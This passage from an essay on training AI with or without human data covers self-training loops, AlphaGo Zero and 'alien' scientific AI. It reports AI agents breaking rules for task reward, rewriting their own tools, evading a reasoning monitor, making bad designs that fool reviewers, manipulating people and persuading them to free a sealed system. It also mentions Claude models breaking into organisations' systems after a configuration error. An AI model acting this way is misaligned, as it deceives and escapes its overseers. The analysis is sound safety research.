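| Das and colleagues | Rewriting its instructions, memory or tools | Safety tests failed | 24% → 32% |
| Cho and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | Harmful answers | Down 3 points on average |
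| Cho and colleagues | Copying worked solutions | Harmful answers | Up 25 points on average |
| *Shortcuts and Boundaries* | Task reward only | Tasks completed within the rules | 72.9% → 25.0% |
| *Shortcuts and Boundaries* | Task reward and fixed penalty | Tasks completed within the rules | 72.9% → 91.7% |

Whether a system is isolated or open doesn't explain these results. The coding agent worked on real faults, and the models that copied solutions learned from outside material, yet both became less safe. Outside data about tasks can keep an agent competent without keeping it safe. At least in these experiments, it matters more whether any part of the training rewards or preserves safe behaviour.

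Cho and colleagues' null result is also an average across models whose results varied. Their 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the 1,000 prompts in the largest test before reinforcement learning with a checker and 15.7% afterwards, a rise of nearly four standard errors. Its rate changed little on the four smaller tests. Other models started with much higher rates and improved, which brought the average down. Reinforcement learning with a checker therefore doesn't generally make models more harmful, but it is less clear that this holds for models that start out fairly safe.

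*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies the closest match to the loop in Wang and colleagues' theory. It reports that aligned models, starting from their own safe answers, became misaligned over successive rounds of training on their own output. This happened in two model families, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The result is good evidence that alignment can decay without any bad examples at the start. The researchers haven't yet tested whether this also happens when a model selects coding tasks to improve its skills, which is closer to how developers would use such a loop.

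### Rules and reference copies that stay fixed

A system that no longer gets fresh human input can still keep some earlier human input. Before cutting off new input, developers can freeze a copy of the original model or write rules that the system can't change.

Suppose a frozen copy of the original model produces 10% of the 100,000 samples in each round. A safe behaviour that the original model showed once in 1,000 times will appear about ten times per round in the copy's samples, and the chance that it is missing from them in a given round is about 1 in 22,000. The decay in the fourth step therefore rarely starts, even though no new data comes from outside. Wang and colleagues' proof does not cover this arrangement because it assumes that every agent retrains in every round.

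Developers can also penalise the model for moving away from the frozen copy, as with an anchor policy. Cho and colleagues worked out what this does to safety. If training reaches its optimum, the change in the share of safe answers is

$$\Delta_{\text{safety}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

For each way of answering, $s$ is the chance that the answer is safe and $g$ is the chance that it succeeds. $\beta$ is the strength of the pull, and the averages are over the frozen model's answers. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

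If unsafe methods work better, the pull towards the frozen model has to be strong to limit their use. Suppose the frozen model uses a reckless method 10% of the time, and that method succeeds 80% of the time while a careful one succeeds 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model will be reckless 12% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it will be reckless 45% of the time. Cho and colleagues used values of 0.001 or less in their own training. With values that low, the model would eventually use the reckless method virtually every time. The pull therefore probably doesn't explain why harmfulness stayed level. More likely, their mathematics problems gave little reward for unsafe behaviour, or training stopped before harmfulness could rise.

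Fixed rules have some experimental support. The penalty in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* raised safe completion well above its starting level. No one had to judge new examples, because a program can check whether an agent used a resource without permission. *SAHOO* (2026) combines fixed constraints with a measure of how far a self-improving system has drifted, and reports stable alignment on three kinds of task. It is still unclear how well its drift detector would withstand deliberate evasion.

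Two of the remedies Wang and colleagues propose also don't need new human judgements. One is a filter with hard-coded rules. The other regularly compares the system with the original model and partially resets it if it has moved too far. Wang and colleagues treat both as outside intervention, so the trilemma depends partly on what counts as isolation. If isolation forbids even a rule that someone wrote at the start, the trilemma excludes very little that a developer would want to build. Their experiments didn't include either remedy.

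A fixed check can still miss problems outside what it examines. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of danger. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool it uses. A frozen copy has a similar limit. It preserves how the original model behaved in situations that model had already encountered, so it can't show how people would want the system to use a newly acquired ability.

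## When human data limits a system or makes it more dangerous

A frozen copy of an earlier model preserves that model's mistakes as well as its good conduct, and human records can preserve people's mistakes on a much larger scale. Critics of human data argue that it can limit what a system learns, keep its ideas too close to ours and teach it how to manipulate us.

### The ceiling

The best evidence for a cap comes from Go. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. For each position, its network gives a probability $p(a)$ for every move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. A search then looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations and produces better move probabilities, $\pi(a)$. Once the game is over, with result $z$ (1 for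 a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term corrects the network's estimate of who will win, the second pulls its moves towards those the search favoured, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network learns to guess immediately what the search took 1,600 simulations to find, which makes the next search stronger.

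To find out what human games would have contributed, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on games between amateurs. They kept the formula, but $\pi(a)$ was now 1 for the move the person had played and 0 for every other move. (They also gave the first term much less weight.)

| Test on professional games | Learned from human games | Self-taught, 3 days | Self-taught, 40 days, larger network |
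|---|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The network that learned from people was better at predicting what professionals would do, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. (The paper's text also credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who would win, but its own table shows the opposite.)

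Suppose that in one position, 60% of experts play a move that wins 45% of the time, and the other 40% play one that wins 60% of the time. A network that copies the more popular move matches most of the experts but wins 45% of its games, while one that learns from results matches fewer experts and wins 60%. Copying limits a system to its teachers' level where experts tend to make the same mistake, but not where their mistakes differ. If half the experts find the best move and the rest are split among ten different mistakes, the most popular move is the best one, and a network that always plays it will outplay any of the experts.

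DeepMind's explanation, in a blog post quoted by Scientific American, was that the new method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In the most famous result, after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. This is weaker evidence for DeepMind's explanation than it looks, because the losing version also had an older type of network. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same games, two changes to the design added about 600 points each on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. A player 1,200 points ahead should win about 999 games in 1,000, so the new design could explain a 100–0 score whatever the training data.

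A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so starting with human data didn't hold it to a human level. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training. The human games may have left Master with habits that self-play never removed, but Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, and we can't tell from the match how much each contributed to its loss.

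### Does the ceiling apply outside games?

Silver and Sutton generalise from results like these to most of science. They expect AI developers to use up the best human data soon, and point out that existing data doesn't contain theorems or technologies that have yet to be discovered. Imitation also passes on errors. They suggest that an agent that had learned from the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. Such an agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge" unless it has real-world data to test what it has learned.

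The historical examples support only part of this argument. The physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had learned it from books, and they needed it to recognise which measurements didn't fit. Experiments corrected the human record, but people used that record to decide which experiments were worth doing. Silver and Sutton's claim is also narrower than it may sound, since they doubt that imitating people "in isolation" can reach superhuman ability in many important fields.

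The mathematical results of 2026 fit the narrower claim. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of its weaker "quasi" form both came from models that had first learned from human text, and both went beyond anything mathematicians had achieved. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's own example, also started from human proofs. Human data didn't limit what these systems could achieve, because a checker or further training could reward results that no person had written down.

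Human data is probably a more useful starting point in mathematics than in Go. Even a random game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from in its first game. A random attempt at a proof almost never works. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 100 options at each step and only one of them correct. Random attempts will succeed once in $10^{40}$ tries. A model that has learned from human proofs to pick the right step half the time will succeed about once in a million tries, which is often enough for a large training run to find proofs. A curriculum that starts with very easy theorems could close some of this gap without human data, but something would still have to decide which theorems help prove harder ones.

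None of this shows that starting from human data is harmless. A system that had invented its own mathematics might have found a shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or it might have found no proof. No one has run a test in mathematics comparable to the match between AlphaGo Zero and Master, so we don't know how large any handicap is.

In fields without a clear winner, the argument that human data limits a system depends on whether outcomes can prove the experts wrong. A bridge can fall down and a drug can fail its trial, so a system that learns from these outcomes can discover the experts' mistakes. For a joke or a wedding speech, people's reactions are a large part of what success means. A system could be funnier than any comedian, but only if people found it funnier. Human judgement can still limit a system in such fields if it is collected too early, as when a listener needs a week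 to appreciate a song, but the remedy is to collect human data later.

Silver and Sutton concede that the self-taught systems of the 2010s never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and they say this is why the field turned to human data. They add in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes people.

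### Ideas that scientists would miss

An AI that thinks as people do may add little, even where human data doesn't limit its ability, because so many people can already do that thinking. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, asked whether imitating human researchers is the best use of AI when the world already has tens of millions of scientists and engineers. They proposed building systems that avoid the conclusions people are likely to reach.

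The idea has a precedent in the work of information scientist Don Swanson. One body of research linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to blood thickness, and another showed that fish oil makes blood less thick. Swanson combined these findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment, which experiments later supported. Specialists in either field were unlikely to make the connection because neither group read the other's work.

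Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, turned this into an algorithm. They first had to predict which discoveries people would make:

1. The software builds a network that links each research paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions.
2. It takes random walks through the network. A walk might start at ferroelectricity (a kind of electric polarisation that is useful in sensors), pick a paper that mentions it, move to one of the authors, pick another of that author's papers, and move to a material in it.
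3. It removes the authors from the walks and treats what is left as sentences. A language-processing method then places items close together if they often occur near each other.
4. It predicts that the 50 materials closest to the property will be the next ones that scientists report as having it.

A walk imitates how a person might connect two subjects, through their own earlier work or a conversation with a co-author. If no scientist works on both, few walks will pass from one to the other.

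For energy materials, the software used papers published before 2001, and the researchers checked its predictions against discoveries up to 2018. It was about twice as precise as an earlier method that learned from the words in the papers' abstracts. For matching existing drugs to 100 diseases, it was 43% more precise. For COVID-19, between 36% and 38% of its predictions entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text method. (The paper calls this 350% to 400% higher, but it is between 3.6 and 3.8 times as high, or 260% to 280% higher.)

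Only part of this gain comes from knowing about scientists. A version that ignored authors and moved only between materials and properties still did much better than the text method, perhaps because it left out irrelevant words. For some properties, such as the ability to turn light into electricity, it did about as well as the full version. Information about authors helped most where little research had been published. A trial shows that researchers thought a drug worth testing, not that it works, so the COVID-19 result also measures attention, though that is the right thing to measure when predicting what people will do next.

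### Strange but plausible

Sourati and Evans then reversed the prediction. For each material they measured its plausibility $P$, based on how closely the literature's language connects it to the property, and its unfamiliarity $U$, based on how many steps apart the two are in the network of papers and authors. In simplified form, the score of a candidate is

$$(1-|\beta|)\,P + \beta\,U$$

and $\beta$ works as a dial:

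| $\beta$ | What the search favours or finds |
|---|---|
| −1 | The most familiar ideas, whether plausible or not |
| 0 | The most plausible ideas, whoever might think of them |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | The best balance for most properties |
| About 0.4 | Scientific merit begins to collapse |
| 1 | The least familiar ideas, whether plausible or not |

Suppose one candidate has a plausibility of 0.9 and an unfamiliarity of 0.1, and another has 0.8 and 0.6. At $\beta = 0$, the familiar candidate wins 0.9 to 0.8. At $\beta = 0.25$, the unfamiliar one wins 0.75 to 0.70. If $\beta$ is high enough, a third candidate with a plausibility of 0.1 and an unfamiliarity of 1 will beat them both, and the search will return nonsense.

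As the researchers raised the setting, scientists were less likely to have made the predicted discoveries, and generally took longer to make the ones they did. The merit of the ideas fell only at much higher settings. In the cases examined, it even rose above the average for published discoveries before it collapsed. This suggests that scientists crowd into areas where the easy discoveries have already been made, and that good ideas lie in the gaps between fields.

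However, nobody tested these ideas in a laboratory. Sourati and Evans judged merit by calculation, which they could do for only about 45% of the properties. For materials that turn heat into electricity, they used a quantity from quantum-mechanical simulation. For diseases, they used how close a drug's targets are to the disease in a map of interacting proteins, which doesn't show that the drug would cure it. All these scores rest on scientists' existing theories, so a high score suggests that people have overlooked something their own theories favour. It can't identify an idea that those theories misjudge, which is the kind of discovery Silver and Sutton care about most.

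*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls the 2023 system a "cultural alien" because its ideas were unfamiliar but scientists could understand them. It reserves "cognitive alien" for a system whose predictions no scientist could understand or represent. The evidence that difference is valuable comes from cultural aliens, so it gives little support to building systems that people can't understand.

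In his public talk *The Case For Alien AI*, Evans goes further and calls for AI that is as non-human as possible while still able to communicate. His group's model of human discovery could predict more than 90% of new combinations of ideas in fields from biology to physics, but those it missed tended to be the most important, judging by citations and awards. These surprising ideas came disproportionately from people who had brought the methods of one field into another. This is a good argument for variety, but the successful outsiders were all human and could explain their results to their new colleagues.

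The main reply to the case for alien AI is that such AI itself depends on human data. Sourati and Evans found unfamiliar ideas by mapping the familiar ones, then used the human literature again to discard the absurd ones. A system without such a map can be original only by accident. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences before settling on new ones, and people could tell which were new only by comparing them with human games. Researchers looking for new chess concepts in AlphaZero also needed human games for comparison. Novelty search has a similar limitation, because it measures novelty against the system's own past.

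The critics still have an important point, because the data that supplies an anchor policy can also supply something to move away from. In the formula, this only requires changing the sign of $\beta$. A developer should pull a robot towards human habits if it needs to pass people on the expected side, but may do better to push a search for a new battery material away from those habits.

### Systems that know how to persuade

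Knowing what people think also makes it easier to influence them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argued for more work on advanced AI that doesn't model people. They use "human model" to mean anything that represents how people think, behave or judge, such as a network that predicts whether a person will approve of a plan.

Their main worry is that human approval becomes a weaker check on a system that has learned to predict it. They imagine asking a very capable system to design public transport for a new city. Engineers first test the system on invented cities, and its designs look good. If the system has learned about transport but nothing about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. But if it has learned what people approve of, it may be producing designs that look good to the engineers without being good.

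Suppose a share $g$ of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve a share $a$ of the good ones and a share $b$ of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}$$

Suppose only 10% of the first system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. Approval then raises the probability that a design is good from 10% to 67%. Suppose the second system understands passengers, so half its designs are good, but it also makes bad designs attractive enough that reviewers approve 60% of them. If reviewers still approve 90% of the good ones, approval raises the probability only from 50% to 60%.

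The example also shows a limit to the argument. If understanding passengers made 70% of the second system's designs good, 78% of its approved designs would be good, and the city would be better off with that system despite the weaker review. Kumar and Garrabrant's point is strongest where a single bad design would be a disaster, because then people rely on the review to catch it.

OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o was a weak check on the model because it relied on the same sort of user approval that had helped train it.

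Keeping human models out doesn't make a review fully independent. If reviewers reject a design and engineers change the system until one passes, the process still selects for whatever gets past the reviewers. With the 5% error rate above, the chance that at least one of 14 bad designs passes is 51%. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem but expect it to be much weaker than when training itself optimises for approval, because engineers might go through a dozen versions while training makes millions of adjustments.

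Even a system that knows nothing about people can learn to pass their tests if it takes them often enough, as Charles Ofria's self-copying programs did.

Manipulation is the more direct danger. A tutor that can predict which explanation a pupil will understand needs much the same knowledge as a fraudster who predicts which story a victim will believe. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore think that a small design change or a bug could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that manipulates them. They also expect bugs to do more damage when a system's goal refers directly to people. A misplaced minus sign would make a puzzle-solving system avoid solving puzzles, but it would make a system meant to satisfy human preferences try to frustrate them. A detailed enough model of a person might also be able to suffer.

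Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments for avoiding human models aren't meant to be decisive, and they list difficulties with the approach. Someone still has to turn a vague wish into an exact task, and a system without human models can't help with this. Human models may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks. And even an abstract task contains some information about the people who set it.

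Another objection is that people can't supervise a system closely without teaching it about themselves. If engineers read its plans and correct the ones they dislike, it can learn from the corrections what they dislike. A system that must never learn about people would have to do without much of this supervision, which might reduce safety more than the ignorance increases it. A system without a model of people also couldn't notice when its behaviour worries or upsets them and change course, an ability Silver and Sutton count as a safety benefit.

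Evans proposes a different answer to the danger, in which AIs with varied perspectives check one another, as parliaments and courts check a king. Variety helps in principle. If three auditors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if 5% of harmful actions fall into a blind spot that they share, adding auditors with the same blind spot will never bring the share they all miss below 5%. The auditors also need a standard of what counts as harm to people, and it is hard to see where they could get one except from people.

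### The sealed virtual world

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual environment is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes an earlier, extreme version of this approach, in which intelligence evolves inside simulated worlds that people create and monitor. Chalmers thought this was the most plausible route to superhuman AI, and also the safest, as long as nothing could get out.

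By 2010 he had concluded that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless, because a mind in a virtual world is useful to us only if it affects us somehow, even if all we do is watch it. Watching it lets information out, and a sufficiently intelligent system could use that information to persuade people to let it out too, for instance by promising to cure diseases.

Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from getting in as well. An AI that has read human books can work out how people think, and could find the right thing to say or do even if nobody spoke to it. He recommended avoiding communication with the AI and leaving as few clues as possible that the virtual world had a designer, or who the designer was. He still expected a superintelligent system to escape if it wanted to. But he thought sealed worlds would give people time to study the early, weaker systems, and would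 almost certainly be safer than starting with robots.

The dilemma is less severe for some outputs, because they are much easier to use safely than others. Suppose the sealed system produces only formal proofs, and a proof checker outside it reports whether each one is valid. People could then rely on a theorem without reading anything the system wrote, so the system would have almost no chance to persuade them of anything. But this works only for problems with exact checkers. Treatment plans and transport designs have none, so somebody would have to be persuaded that they were good before using them.

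The isolation also has to work in practice. A configuration error gave outside access to the Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to give it to them.

Sealing the simulation does nothing to give the system good values, which is its greatest drawback. Chalmers himself thought that systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction were not especially likely to defer to another species, and he saw some advantage in AI based on human brains, whose faults we at least understand. People could select for kind behaviour inside the simulation, but the inhabitants would have learned to be kind to one another, and nobody could observe how they treat humans without telling them that humans exist.

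### Data about things and data about people

Most of these objections apply to data about people and much less to measurements of the physical world. Silver and Sutton want more real-world data because it can correct human error. Their argument favors grounding in real-world data over grounding in human data, and it doesn't support learning in a closed loop.

A sealed world built from physical data could also be realistic without revealing much about its makers. A simulator could have accurate friction, weather and chemistry but contain no human language, faces or history. A system trained in it might become very good at designing materials while learning almost nothing about how to persuade people.

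But the two kinds of data overlap. A chemistry paper reports a measurement, and also shows which measurements chemists think are worth making. The height of a warehouse's shelves roughly reflects the height of its workers. The order log that grounds the warehouse robot's tasks also records what people buy and when. The robot could learn how often each task occurs from weekly totals for each product, so the company wouldn't need to give it the customers' names or messages.

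The less data a system has about people, the more exactly they have to specify what they want. Suppose someone asks a system with only physical data to design a railway with the shortest possible journey times. Its trains might accelerate so hard that standing passengers fall over, since neither the request nor the data includes the fact that passengers can fall. An engineer can add limits on acceleration, noise, and the distance between stations. Each limit is a piece of human data that someone must remember and write down, whereas a system trained on people's accounts of train journeys might have learned all three.

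Developers can also train a system on some of the human data, so that it learns what a comfortable journey is, and keep a separate group of reviewers whose judgements never enter the training. This preserves only some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because people resemble one another, and a system that has learned what pleases one group can make a good guess at what will please the next. The reviewers therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on how a design looks to them, such as a trial run with real passengers.
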